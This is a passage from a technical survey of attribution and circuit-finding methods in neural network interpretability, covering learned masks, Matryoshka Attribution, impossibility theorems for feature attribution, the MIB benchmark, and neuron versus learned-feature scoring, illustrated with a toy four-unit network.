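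| Unit | Removed alone | Regression, q = 10% | Regression, q = 50% | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

As q, the share of units removed, approaches zero, the scores approach the single-removal effects, and as q approaches one, they approach the denoising effects. The choice of q therefore affects what the scores measure, as does the choice of baseline. Removing few units at a time keeps the network close to its normal state but rarely removes a unit and its backup together.

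A high correlation can also hide bad predictions for particular groups. With q = 10%, the constant b is 0.81, so the formula predicts an output of 0.31 when A and B are both missing and D is present, but the true output is −0.5. The correlation is still 0.87 because only 1% of the random sets lack both A and B.

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose filters for removal. Deleting eight filters from ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on images in which a blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They scored the filters on ten images with and without the square, then removed 25 filters, which raised accuracy on images with the square to 84%. Accuracy on normal images changed by no more than one percentage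 point. The second experiment is particularly good evidence because the researchers planted the fault themselves and knew what the filters had to respond to.

### Learned masks

A researcher can use gradient descent to search for a small set of units that preserves the behaviour, instead of sampling subsets at random. Each unit gets a gate, as in Mozer and Smolensky's derivation, but here training opens and closes the gates. Training adjusts all the gates together, so it can account for backups and for units that work only in combination.

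A gate that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this with a random gate called the *hard concrete*. For each gate, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / β)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1

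Here a is the number that training adjusts and β is a constant. The second line stretches the range of s slightly and clips the ends, so the gate z is often exactly closed or exactly open. With a = 0 and β = 0.5, it is closed 23% of the time, fully open 23% of the time and partly open otherwise. The partly open values give training a gradient to follow. The program minimises

error with the gates in place + λ × expected number of gates that are not closed

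Louizos and colleagues trained the gates and weights together to make networks smaller. Researchers looking for circuits freeze the weights and train only the gates. When a gate is closed, they often replace the unit's activation with its activation on another input instead of setting it to zero.

λ is hard to choose. Suppose the error in the four-unit network is the squared difference between the masked output and 0.5. Keeping A and D gives exactly the right output, so the loss is just the penalty, 2λ. Keeping nothing gives an output of 0 and a loss of 0.25. With λ = 0.12, the best mask keeps two units, but with λ = 0.13, it keeps none, and no value of λ produces a one-unit mask.

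Real models have similar tuning problems. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) puts gates on the connections between components and replaces λ with a penalty for missing a target size. At first, training stalled with too many connections left, and adding gates on the components themselves helped remove more. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which uses a similar penalty, reports the best performance near the chosen target size, so a much smaller or larger set needs another training run. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the search for good settings took 32 rounds of eight runs each. The resulting masks were much smaller than sets with the same loss chosen by gradient attribution, which suggests that the extra work can be worthwhile.

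Discarding low-scoring connections first and training masks only on the rest takes less compute. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) does this but warns against discarding too much, because components that work together can have low individual scores. Its example is a group of heads in GPT-2 that stop later heads from attending to a repeated name. If the first step removes these heads, mask training cannot restore them.

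### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the size penalty and train for every set size at once. Each of the n units has a score sᵢ, which starts at zero. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to n − 1, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
2. Find the constant c that makes the mask values αᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c) add up to k.
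3. Run the model on the first prompt, but give each unit αᵢ × (the activation it computes) + (1 − αᵢ) × (its activation on the second prompt).
4. Calculate the loss and adjust the scores in the direction that lowers it.

The mask in step 2 is a *soft top-k mask*. It keeps k units' worth of activation in total, spread over all the units, with more for those that score higher. This gives every score a gradient without the need for random gates.

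For the four-unit network, let x = 0 replace the second prompt, and let the aim be to make F as large as possible. All the scores start equal, so a budget of 1 gives each unit a mask value of 0.25. A + B is then 0.5, below the cap, and raising the mask values of A, B, C and D changes F at rates of 1, 1, 0 and −0.5. With a budget of 3, the mask values are 0.75. A + B is then past the cap, so the rates are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The change in each score is proportional to

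α(1 − α) × (the unit's rate − the average rate)

The average appears because the budget is fixed, so keeping more of one unit means keeping less of the others.

| Unit | Change in score, k = 1 | Change in score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.117 | +0.023 |
| B | +0.117 | +0.023 |
| C | −0.070 | +0.023 |
| D | −0.164 | −0.070 |

Small budgets give A and B credit that a gradient at x = 1 would miss. This resembles Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that, with many units and plain gradient descent, the expected scores after one step are proportional to a version of Integrated Gradients that gives extra weight to the middle of the path, minus its average over all units. For the four-unit network, this formula gives 0.375, 0.375, −0.125 and −0.625, which are the conductances minus their average of 0.125.

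From the second step on, the mask is uneven and the methods differ. The gradients are now taken on a model in which the low-scoring units are already mostly patched, so a unit's score can rise if its backup has been ranked low. On the benchmark described in the next section, a version that did not learn the mask did about as well as Integrated Gradients, and the full method did much better.

**One ordering gives sets of every size.** Raising the budget to allow a larger set raises c and therefore every mask value. When researchers later keep only the k highest-scoring units, each smaller set is contained in the larger ones, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name. A single run therefore provides a set of every size. Training separate masks over a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation in the study's comparison.

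Requiring smaller sets to nest inside larger ones can exclude the best set of a given size. Suppose the output is the larger of 0.6P and min(Q, R), with every activation equal to 1. The best single unit is P, which gives 0.6, and the best pair is Q and R, which gives 1. No single ordering of the units can produce both, because the best pair doesn't include P. This may matter little in practice. Arora and colleagues trained masks separately at different sizes and found that, on average, 97% of a smaller set's members were also in the larger set with one method, and 90% with another. These sets consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the agreement might not hold for single neurons.

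The method still needs some tuning. Scoring MLP neurons required changing a setting in Adam, a standard training algorithm, because the default discarded most of the information about each gradient's size.

The loss also determines what a high score means. Arora and colleagues usually trained the scores to maximise a logit difference. In the four-unit network, an equivalent loss ranks D last, because removing D raises F. A loss that measures the distance from the original output would keep D, because removing it changes the output from 0.5 to 1.

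*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) varies the set size in a fixed order instead of at random. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, measures each set's causal effect and updates the chance of including each head. The sets start large to cover many heads quickly, then shrink until a set's effect is informative about its individual heads.

### More than one sufficient set

At x = 1, A and D together give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, exactly the output of the full network. B and D together also give 0.5. No smaller set does, so the network has two smallest sufficient sets, and improving the search cannot establish which one is right.

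Methods handle the tie differently. Random gates will probably select A in some runs and B in others. Matryoshka Attribution gives A and B identical updates at every step, so their scores stay equal and their order is arbitrary.

Using more inputs can show that both A and B matter. At x = 0.4, the full network gives 0.6, but A and D alone give only 0.2. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best mask keeps A, B and D when λ is below about 0.02. When λ is 0.05, it is better to keep only one of A and B, and the two choices tie again. More inputs would not help if either unit could replace the other on every input.

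Two papers report evidence of this kind of ambiguity in language models. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports several sets of attention heads that are each sufficient for the same task but have few heads in common. *K-MSHC* (2025) finds somewhat different heads from trial to trial and suggests that each task may have several equivalent circuits. The second result is weaker evidence because an imprecise search would also produce different heads each time.

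Causal Head Gating trains its gates under two pressures, one towards open and the other towards closed. Gates on irrelevant heads follow the pressure, while gates on heads needed for the task stay open. But a redundant unit can look irrelevant. If B's gate stays open in the four-unit network, A's gate can open or close without affecting F at x = 1, just like C's. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which extends the method to find components that affect whether a model answers or abstains, averages its results over several random starts. If half the runs kept A and half kept B, such an average would show that either unit is enough.

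A single smallest set is therefore a poor guide to credit. The set {A, D} leaves out B, although B supplies half of the capped sum in the intact network. Comparing all the smallest sets is more informative because it shows that D is in both, A and B are each in one, and C is in neither.

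## Proofs and benchmarks that test attribution scores

Unlike the four-unit network, a trained network has no known true scores to check a method against. If a method gives a wheel-detecting filter a negative score for "car", detecting wheels may really lower the network's output for "car", or the method may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers have therefore proved theorems about the methods, planted circuits in networks so that they know the answer in advance, and checked whether scores predict the results of interventions.

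### What a complete score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a negative result that covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They considered a user who sees only an input feature's attribution score and wants to know how a small change in that feature would affect the output. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval.

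The user has to decide between two possibilities, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A decision rule turns the score into a choice, perhaps with some randomness. Its *specificity* is its lowest chance of being right among all the models for which the first possibility is true, and its *sensitivity* is the same for the second. The theorem is that, for every rule,

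specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.
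- The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

A function f of one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0). The table lists points on four functions, each of which is linear between those points.

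| Function | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Complete score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling near 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| Flat near 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising near 1, higher at the baseline | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −1 | 1 |

The first three functions get the same score although they behave differently near 1. The fourth behaves exactly like the first near 1 but gets the opposite score because it behaves differently at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when such a model depends on only one feature, that feature must get the score it would get alone.

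Any summary of a model gives the same value to some pairs of different models. The theorem is stronger because the two models differ in exactly the respect the user wants to know about.

This is still a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they show that very simple models can cause errors too. Their example uses the curves f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline of −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. At x = 1, the complete score is 0.36a − 1 and the gradient is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. But if the baseline were always 0.8, the signs would disagree only about 2% of the time.

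Second, they tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and scored features on 20 examples. One task was to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and the other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by running the network with the feature moved up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test.

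The gradient and two related methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs for such copies. On images, all five methods did about as well as guessing. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the features were single pixels and few people would use a heat map to ask about one pixel.

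The theorem does not cover the gradient, which is not complete. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature, as the last column of the table suggests. The theorem also does not cover direct experiments on the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random values detect such an effect with probability at least

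1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five runs are enough for 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs.

Deng and colleagues judged Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value much more favourably. The two results are compatible because a method can divide a total fairly without showing how the output will change. Deng and colleagues' analysis relies on a Taylor expansion, which requires a smooth function, so it applies to ReLU networks only through a smooth approximation.

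### From input features to hidden units

A layer's hidden units can be treated as inputs to the part of the network above them. The theorem then applies to them too, if the method is complete and linear and the upper part can be any of a rich class of networks. Conductance qualifies when the lower part of the network is fixed. If the output is a sum of functions of single units, each unit's conductance is the change in the value of its own function.

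The four-unit network shows what this means in practice. Compare F = min(A + B, 1) − 0.5D with a network that has no cap:

G = 0.5A + 0.5B − 0.5D

At x = 1, both networks output 0.5 and give A, B, C and D the same conductances and Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5), yet they respond differently to A.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the output when A increases by 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
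| Fall in the output when A drops to zero | 0 | 0.5 |

The middle row is an example of the theorem. The last row is not, because setting A to zero moves it to its baseline, which the theorem's conditions exclude. The difference in that row arises because B can replace A in F but not in G.

The theorem is also limited when researchers patch between two similar prompts. Many units' activations differ only slightly between the prompts, and the theorem then applies only to questions about changes smaller than that difference. The theorem also assumes that an activation can move in both directions, but a ReLU unit at zero can't go any lower in the real network.

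More importantly, an auditor has one particular trained network, and the theorem does not rule out informative scores for that network. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests on Inception, conductance predicted the effects of removing filters far better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues scored only inputs in their experiments, so their results do not show how often complete scores fail for hidden units. A complete score seems to come with no general guarantee about what an intervention will do, so people who need to know should probably run the intervention.

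*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies correlated features, which is closer to the problem of A and B. It proves that when one group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature cannot represent even some very simple functions, but scores for whole groups can. In the four-unit network, treating A and B as a group gives the pair a score of 1, and removing both lowers the output by exactly that amount.

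When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is mainly a problem for input features. A hidden unit in one trained network often has no counterpart in another, as the NETtalk experiments showed, so there may be no common ranking of hidden units to keep stable.

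**Training for the task.** Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then looking for a method that optimises for it directly. Arora and colleagues reply that their method, Matryoshka Attribution, does this because the user chooses the loss. The method learns the order in which to keep units, and they point out that only this order matters, so the scores don't have to sum to a particular value.

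The second point is correct but does little to answer the objection, since ordering complete scores cannot add information that the scores lack. The first is much stronger. For the task of keeping the units that make the output large, Matryoshka Attribution ranks A and B first, then C, then D in both F and G, which is a good answer for both networks. But a method optimised for one task is not guaranteed to do well on another, and we can't learn from these identical rankings that removing A alone would lower G and leave F unchanged.

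### Networks with a planted circuit

Researchers can create a known correct answer by designing it into the test. Shah and colleagues used blue squares and Shrikumar and colleagues used simulated DNA, so they knew what the network should respond to, but not which of its units would carry the information.

Stronger tests fix the internal calculation as well. Researchers can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, or train a transformer so that chosen components play chosen roles. InterpBench is a collection of transformers with known circuits, built by this kind of training. An attribution method scores the connections in one of these models, and the evaluator computes the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit outranks a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

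*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for several versions of *edge attribution patching*, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components. To estimate the effect of a connection from component u to component v, the method multiplies the change in u's output between two runs by the gradient of the model's output with respect to v's input.

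| Method | What replaces the activation | Score on the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.44 |
| Edge attribution patching | activation on a second prompt | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching | mean activation | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching | optimal constant | 0.77 |
| With gradients averaged between two inputs | activation on a second prompt | 0.71 |
| With gradients averaged between two activations | activation on a second prompt | 0.81 |

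Every version found much of the circuit, but none recovered it perfectly. Averaging gradients over activations helped, but averaging them over inputs did not. The differences are modest, so they are weak grounds for preferring one version. The comparison includes only gradient-based methods, so it provides no evidence about ablation, learned masks or Shapley values.

In a planted circuit, designers choose which components take part, whereas ordinary training can spread a job over several components, add backups, or mix one job with others. A method that fails on a planted circuit probably has a real fault, but success is less informative because the circuit may lack these complications.

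### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on models that nobody designed by hand. One half tests how well methods find directions that represent a chosen variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. The other half, which is the relevant one for attribution scores, tests how well methods find circuits.

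It uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are:

- choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple;
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just described as brown;
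- answering grade-school science questions from a collection called ARC, which has an easy and a hard part.

The benchmark includes only model-task pairs on which the model is at least 75% accurate, which leaves 12 pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately. Each example comes with a second prompt that has a different answer. Entrants develop their methods on public examples and submit their attribution scores, which the organisers evaluate on private examples. In the name task, the private sentences use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

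**The faithfulness curve.** For a given size, the organisers keep the highest-ranked part of the model as the circuit and patch everything else with activations from the second prompt. Let m be the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. Then

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with everything patched) / (m for the full model − m with everything patched)

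A circuit that does no better than the fully patched model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. The organisers repeat this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections, so keeping one uses much more of the size limit than keeping a single connection.

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

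They can favour different rankings. For the four-unit network, we can use F instead of the logit difference, set the patched units to zero, and average over circuits of one to four units.

| Order in which units enter the circuit | Faithfulness at each size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| A, D, B, C | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The first ranking leaves D out as long as possible, which produces a larger output than the full network's, so CPR scores it better. CMD scores the second ranking better because it includes D early and reproduces the network's actual output. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including what it does badly.

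### The results and how to read them

Arad and colleagues report on a 2025 competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives CPR on the three combinations that all the listed methods completed.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
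| The same, gradients averaged between inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Actual patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Path effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Selection of stable connections | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Combined scores | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The last three rows are competition entries. The path method measures the effect of a whole route from the input to the output. The selection method recomputes scores on many resamples of the training examples and drops connections whose scores keep changing sign. The combined method averages three kinds of gradient score with a learned mask.

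Averaging gradients raised Qwen's CPR on the name task from 0.26 to 1.63, as we would expect if saturation was hiding important connections. Patching each connection measures its effect exactly, but did worse than averaging gradients on both Qwen tasks. As the redundant pair A and B shows, the exact effects of single changes don't always identify a good circuit.

The selection method did especially well on CMD, with distances of 0.01 to 0.08 on most combinations, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking. One exception was Llama on multiple choice, where the selection method had a distance of 0.45 and the averaged-gradient methods had distances of 0.13 and 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. They did not compare running times, and several entries covered only a few combinations.

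On the planted circuit, edge attribution patching did slightly better with mean activations than with activations from a second prompt. On MIB's name task in GPT-2, the second-prompt version did better, with a distance of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for the mean version. This is probably because MIB itself patches with the second prompt, which favours scores that use the same replacement.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution, applied to connections, led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It was ahead on every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so this ranking may change.

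Such a lead is strong evidence that the method finds sets of connections that produce the intended answer, but weaker evidence that those sets explain the model. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does, relative to the fully patched model. Their faithfulness must therefore differ from the full model's score of 1 by at least 4.6 on average, so they can't closely match the model's behaviour. Much of the gain presumably comes from leaving out parts that work against the answer, as with D.

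Matryoshka Attribution also optimises nearly the same quantity that CPR measures, since it maximises the logit difference over circuits of random size. The private examples guard against memorising particular names, but they cannot show whether a high CPR is useful.

Arora and colleagues criticise the measure on similar grounds. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. The tested sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is calculated on a linear one, so circuits between 50% and 100% of the model account for half the width of the curve and those below 1% account for a hundredth.

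A random ranking therefore gets a CPR of about 0.25. If its faithfulness stays near zero until the circuit contains half the model and then climbs steadily to 1, the area under the curve is a triangle of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Several scores in the competition were little better than a random ranking. For example, attribution patching of whole components scored 0.26 for Llama on both parts of ARC.

**A measure for small circuits.** Arora and colleagues propose another measure, called *compactness*. At each circuit size, they measure the share of examples on which the circuit still ranks the original answer above the second prompt's answer. They then average these shares over the logarithm of the size, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. The result can't exceed 1, so exaggerating the answer doesn't raise a circuit's score. But the measure ignores partial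 effects too small to change which answer ranks higher.

The methods are much closer on this measure. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR whether the units were connections, components or neurons, but it was sometimes slightly behind Integrated Gradients on compactness. It could overtake Integrated Gradients if training used small circuits more often, but its CPR would then be lower. Two older mask-learning methods, trained for a single circuit size, did well on CPR, but their circuits were less compact than those found from a single gradient. A lead in CPR is therefore weak evidence that a method is better for finding small circuits to study.

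Arora and colleagues also compared how the methods rank whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Matryoshka Attribution's rankings broadly matched those of the weaker gradient methods for attention heads, and most of the differences were in MLP blocks. Its rankings were closer to those of the methods with better benchmark scores, including actual patching, AttnLRP and learned masks.

This may be because patching a whole MLP block makes a large change, which is why Kramár and colleagues expected attribution patching to do worse on whole layers. Agreement among the stronger methods doesn't prove them right, but they are unlikely to share a gradient error, since actual patching uses no gradients. Fast gradient scores are probably safer for comparing attention heads than for deciding how much an MLP block matters.

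## Neurons, learned features and weights as the elements scored

Researchers disagree about whether to score neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights. When a network uses many neurons for one function, or one neuron for several, even accurate neuron scores are hard to use because ranking the neurons will not separate the functions.

### Neurons and stored facts

Most researchers who study neurons in language models score every neuron on prompts that show a behaviour and keep the k neurons with the highest scores. Then they change those neurons' activations and check whether the behaviour changes. Le and Li looked for language-specific neurons this way, and Han and colleagues did the same for different kinds of reasoning.

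A well-known source of the procedure is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022). Dai and colleagues gave BERT factual sentences with a word missing, such as the name of a country's capital. They scored each neuron in the MLP blocks with Integrated Gradients, raising its activation from zero to its actual value. A neuron might score highly because of a sentence's wording, so they phrased each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly on most versions. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct word less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. They called these "knowledge neurons" and tried to update or erase facts by editing them.

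Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that successful edits do not show where a model stores its knowledge. They used the same editing methods to change a model's grammar, such as whether it matched "this" or "these" with the right form of a noun. Such agreement is a pattern of language, not a fact about the world, so a successful edit is not evidence that the edited neurons store facts.

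Niu and colleagues also found that edited facts often failed to carry over to related questions. For example, a model that had learned a new capital for a country should also change its answer when asked which country that city is the capital of. They concluded that MLP weights hold patterns that influence word choice, and that an account of factual recall must also include attention.

This objection leaves the scores themselves intact, since the neurons do affect which word the model produces.

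### Superposition and learned features

Neurons may also be poor elements because a network can represent more features than a layer has units. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, study a small model of this effect, called *superposition*, that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. The model squeezes its inputs x through a smaller hidden layer and tries to rebuild them:

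output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents one input feature. With five features and two hidden units, the directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, but they cannot all be at right angles to each other. The table shows WᵀWx for such a pentagon when some features are set to 1.

| Feature | Direction (unit 1, unit 2) | Only feature 1 on | Features 1 and 3 on |
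|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If b is −0.31 for every feature, the ReLU removes the interference in the third column and leaves only feature 1, with a value of 0.69. In the last column, the same calculation leaves only feature 2, even though it is inactive in the input. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

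The hidden units are bad elements to score in this model. Unit 1 helps represent all five features, so a high score for it could be due to any of them. The five directions would be better elements.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model used to look for such directions in a real network. It turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Each number is the activation fₖ of a learned feature with its own direction dₖ. The rebuilt activations are the sum of fₖ × dₖ over the features, plus a constant.

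Existing attribution methods need little change to score these features. If g is the list of gradients for the layer's units, the gradient for feature k is the dot product g · dₖ. Attribution patching then gives the feature a score of

(fₖ − fₖ′) × (g · dₖ)

where fₖ′ is the feature's activation on the second input.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used gradient-based scores to build circuits from learned features. On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, these circuits were much smaller than equally faithful circuits made of neurons. They also asked people to judge which features in a classifier's circuit were irrelevant to its task, and removing those features made the classifier generalise better. They also built a pipeline that found thousands of circuits without anyone naming the behaviours in advance.

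Learned features also have drawbacks. The autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the remainder, called the *error term*, can affect the output. Marks and colleagues include it in the circuit as an extra element, but it has no interpretation.

The list of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder, because a larger one tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. If a feature that contributes 1 to the output splits into ten, each active on a tenth of the original inputs, each new feature's score averages 0.1 over all the original inputs. A ranking could then place all ten below features that contribute less than the original did.

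### The neurons' reply

Arora and colleagues, who applied RelP to single neurons, argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place. An MLP block first computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier studies treated each number in this result, the block's output, as a neuron. Arora and colleagues scored the activations instead.

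For example, suppose only one neuron in a block matters, and its activation of 1 adds (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the residual stream. A circuit made of activations needs only one element, while a circuit made of outputs needs all four numbers, each of which also includes whatever other neurons added to it.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the reason is the function that the block applies to each neuron separately. This function makes individual neurons different from arbitrary mixtures of them, so training can favor features that line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the values of its coordinates but not the model's outputs. A coordinate of the MLP output is therefore much like one of the random directions that Szegedy and colleagues examined.

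They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues used, which has four sentence templates, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, they scored elements on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by setting everything outside it to its mean, then set the circuit itself to its mean to check that little of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained.

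With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those made of learned features. RelP eliminated this difference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting the same neuron at two different words as two.

This is strong evidence that circuits can be small without learned features, at least for subject-verb agreement. Neurons and learned features went through the same tests on the same model, and the neurons left no error term.

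But agreement is an easy case for finding a small circuit. The paired sentences cancel everything out of the scores except the difference between singular and plural. The test sentences also follow the same template as the training sentences, so they don't test the circuit on text with a different structure. Arora and colleagues removed the first advantage by scoring neurons without the second sentence, using zero as the baseline. MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits, but the sentences still came from the templates.

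Explaining even a short list of neurons can also require describing many connections between them. When Arora and colleagues looked for the important connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the model's preference. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

**Dallas, Texas and Austin.** A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model must identify the state and then its capital. On the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions were meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that prepare the model to name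 a capital.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling each group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's description.

Selecting neurons by their descriptions makes a tidy explanation more likely, and multiplying an activation by −4 is a drastic change. A more convincing result comes from scaling a single neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation on all 50 questions. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. We would expect this if the neuron helps with the second step, though the result does not rule out a role for other neurons.

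### Groups of neurons that recur

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of ordinary text and scored its neurons on each one by the absolute value of gradient × activation, using the log probability of the model's most likely next word as the output. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and looked for neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then sorted these into groups, which they call communities.

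To check the scores, they used 28 neurons in layer 18 that another team had already linked to addition. On addition problems, the 40 highest-scoring of the layer's 14,336 neurons included 17 of those 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of 15 relevant ones.

**Three tests.** Neurons can appear together without doing anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested each community on new text. They measured how far an intervention moved the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model was certain of a word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%. For a community and a set of layers that contain its neurons, the tests are:

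- *Necessity*: setting the community's neurons in those layers to zero must cause a divergence of at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency*: setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero must cause a divergence of at most 0.2.
- *Layer necessity*: setting the community and the other neurons to zero together must cause a divergence of at least 0.7.

The last test is necessary because some layers hardly matter to some predictions, and any handful of neurons in such a layer would pass the sufficiency test. The second and third interventions leave in place a few neurons that score highly on more than 20% of all texts, since these seem to serve general purposes.

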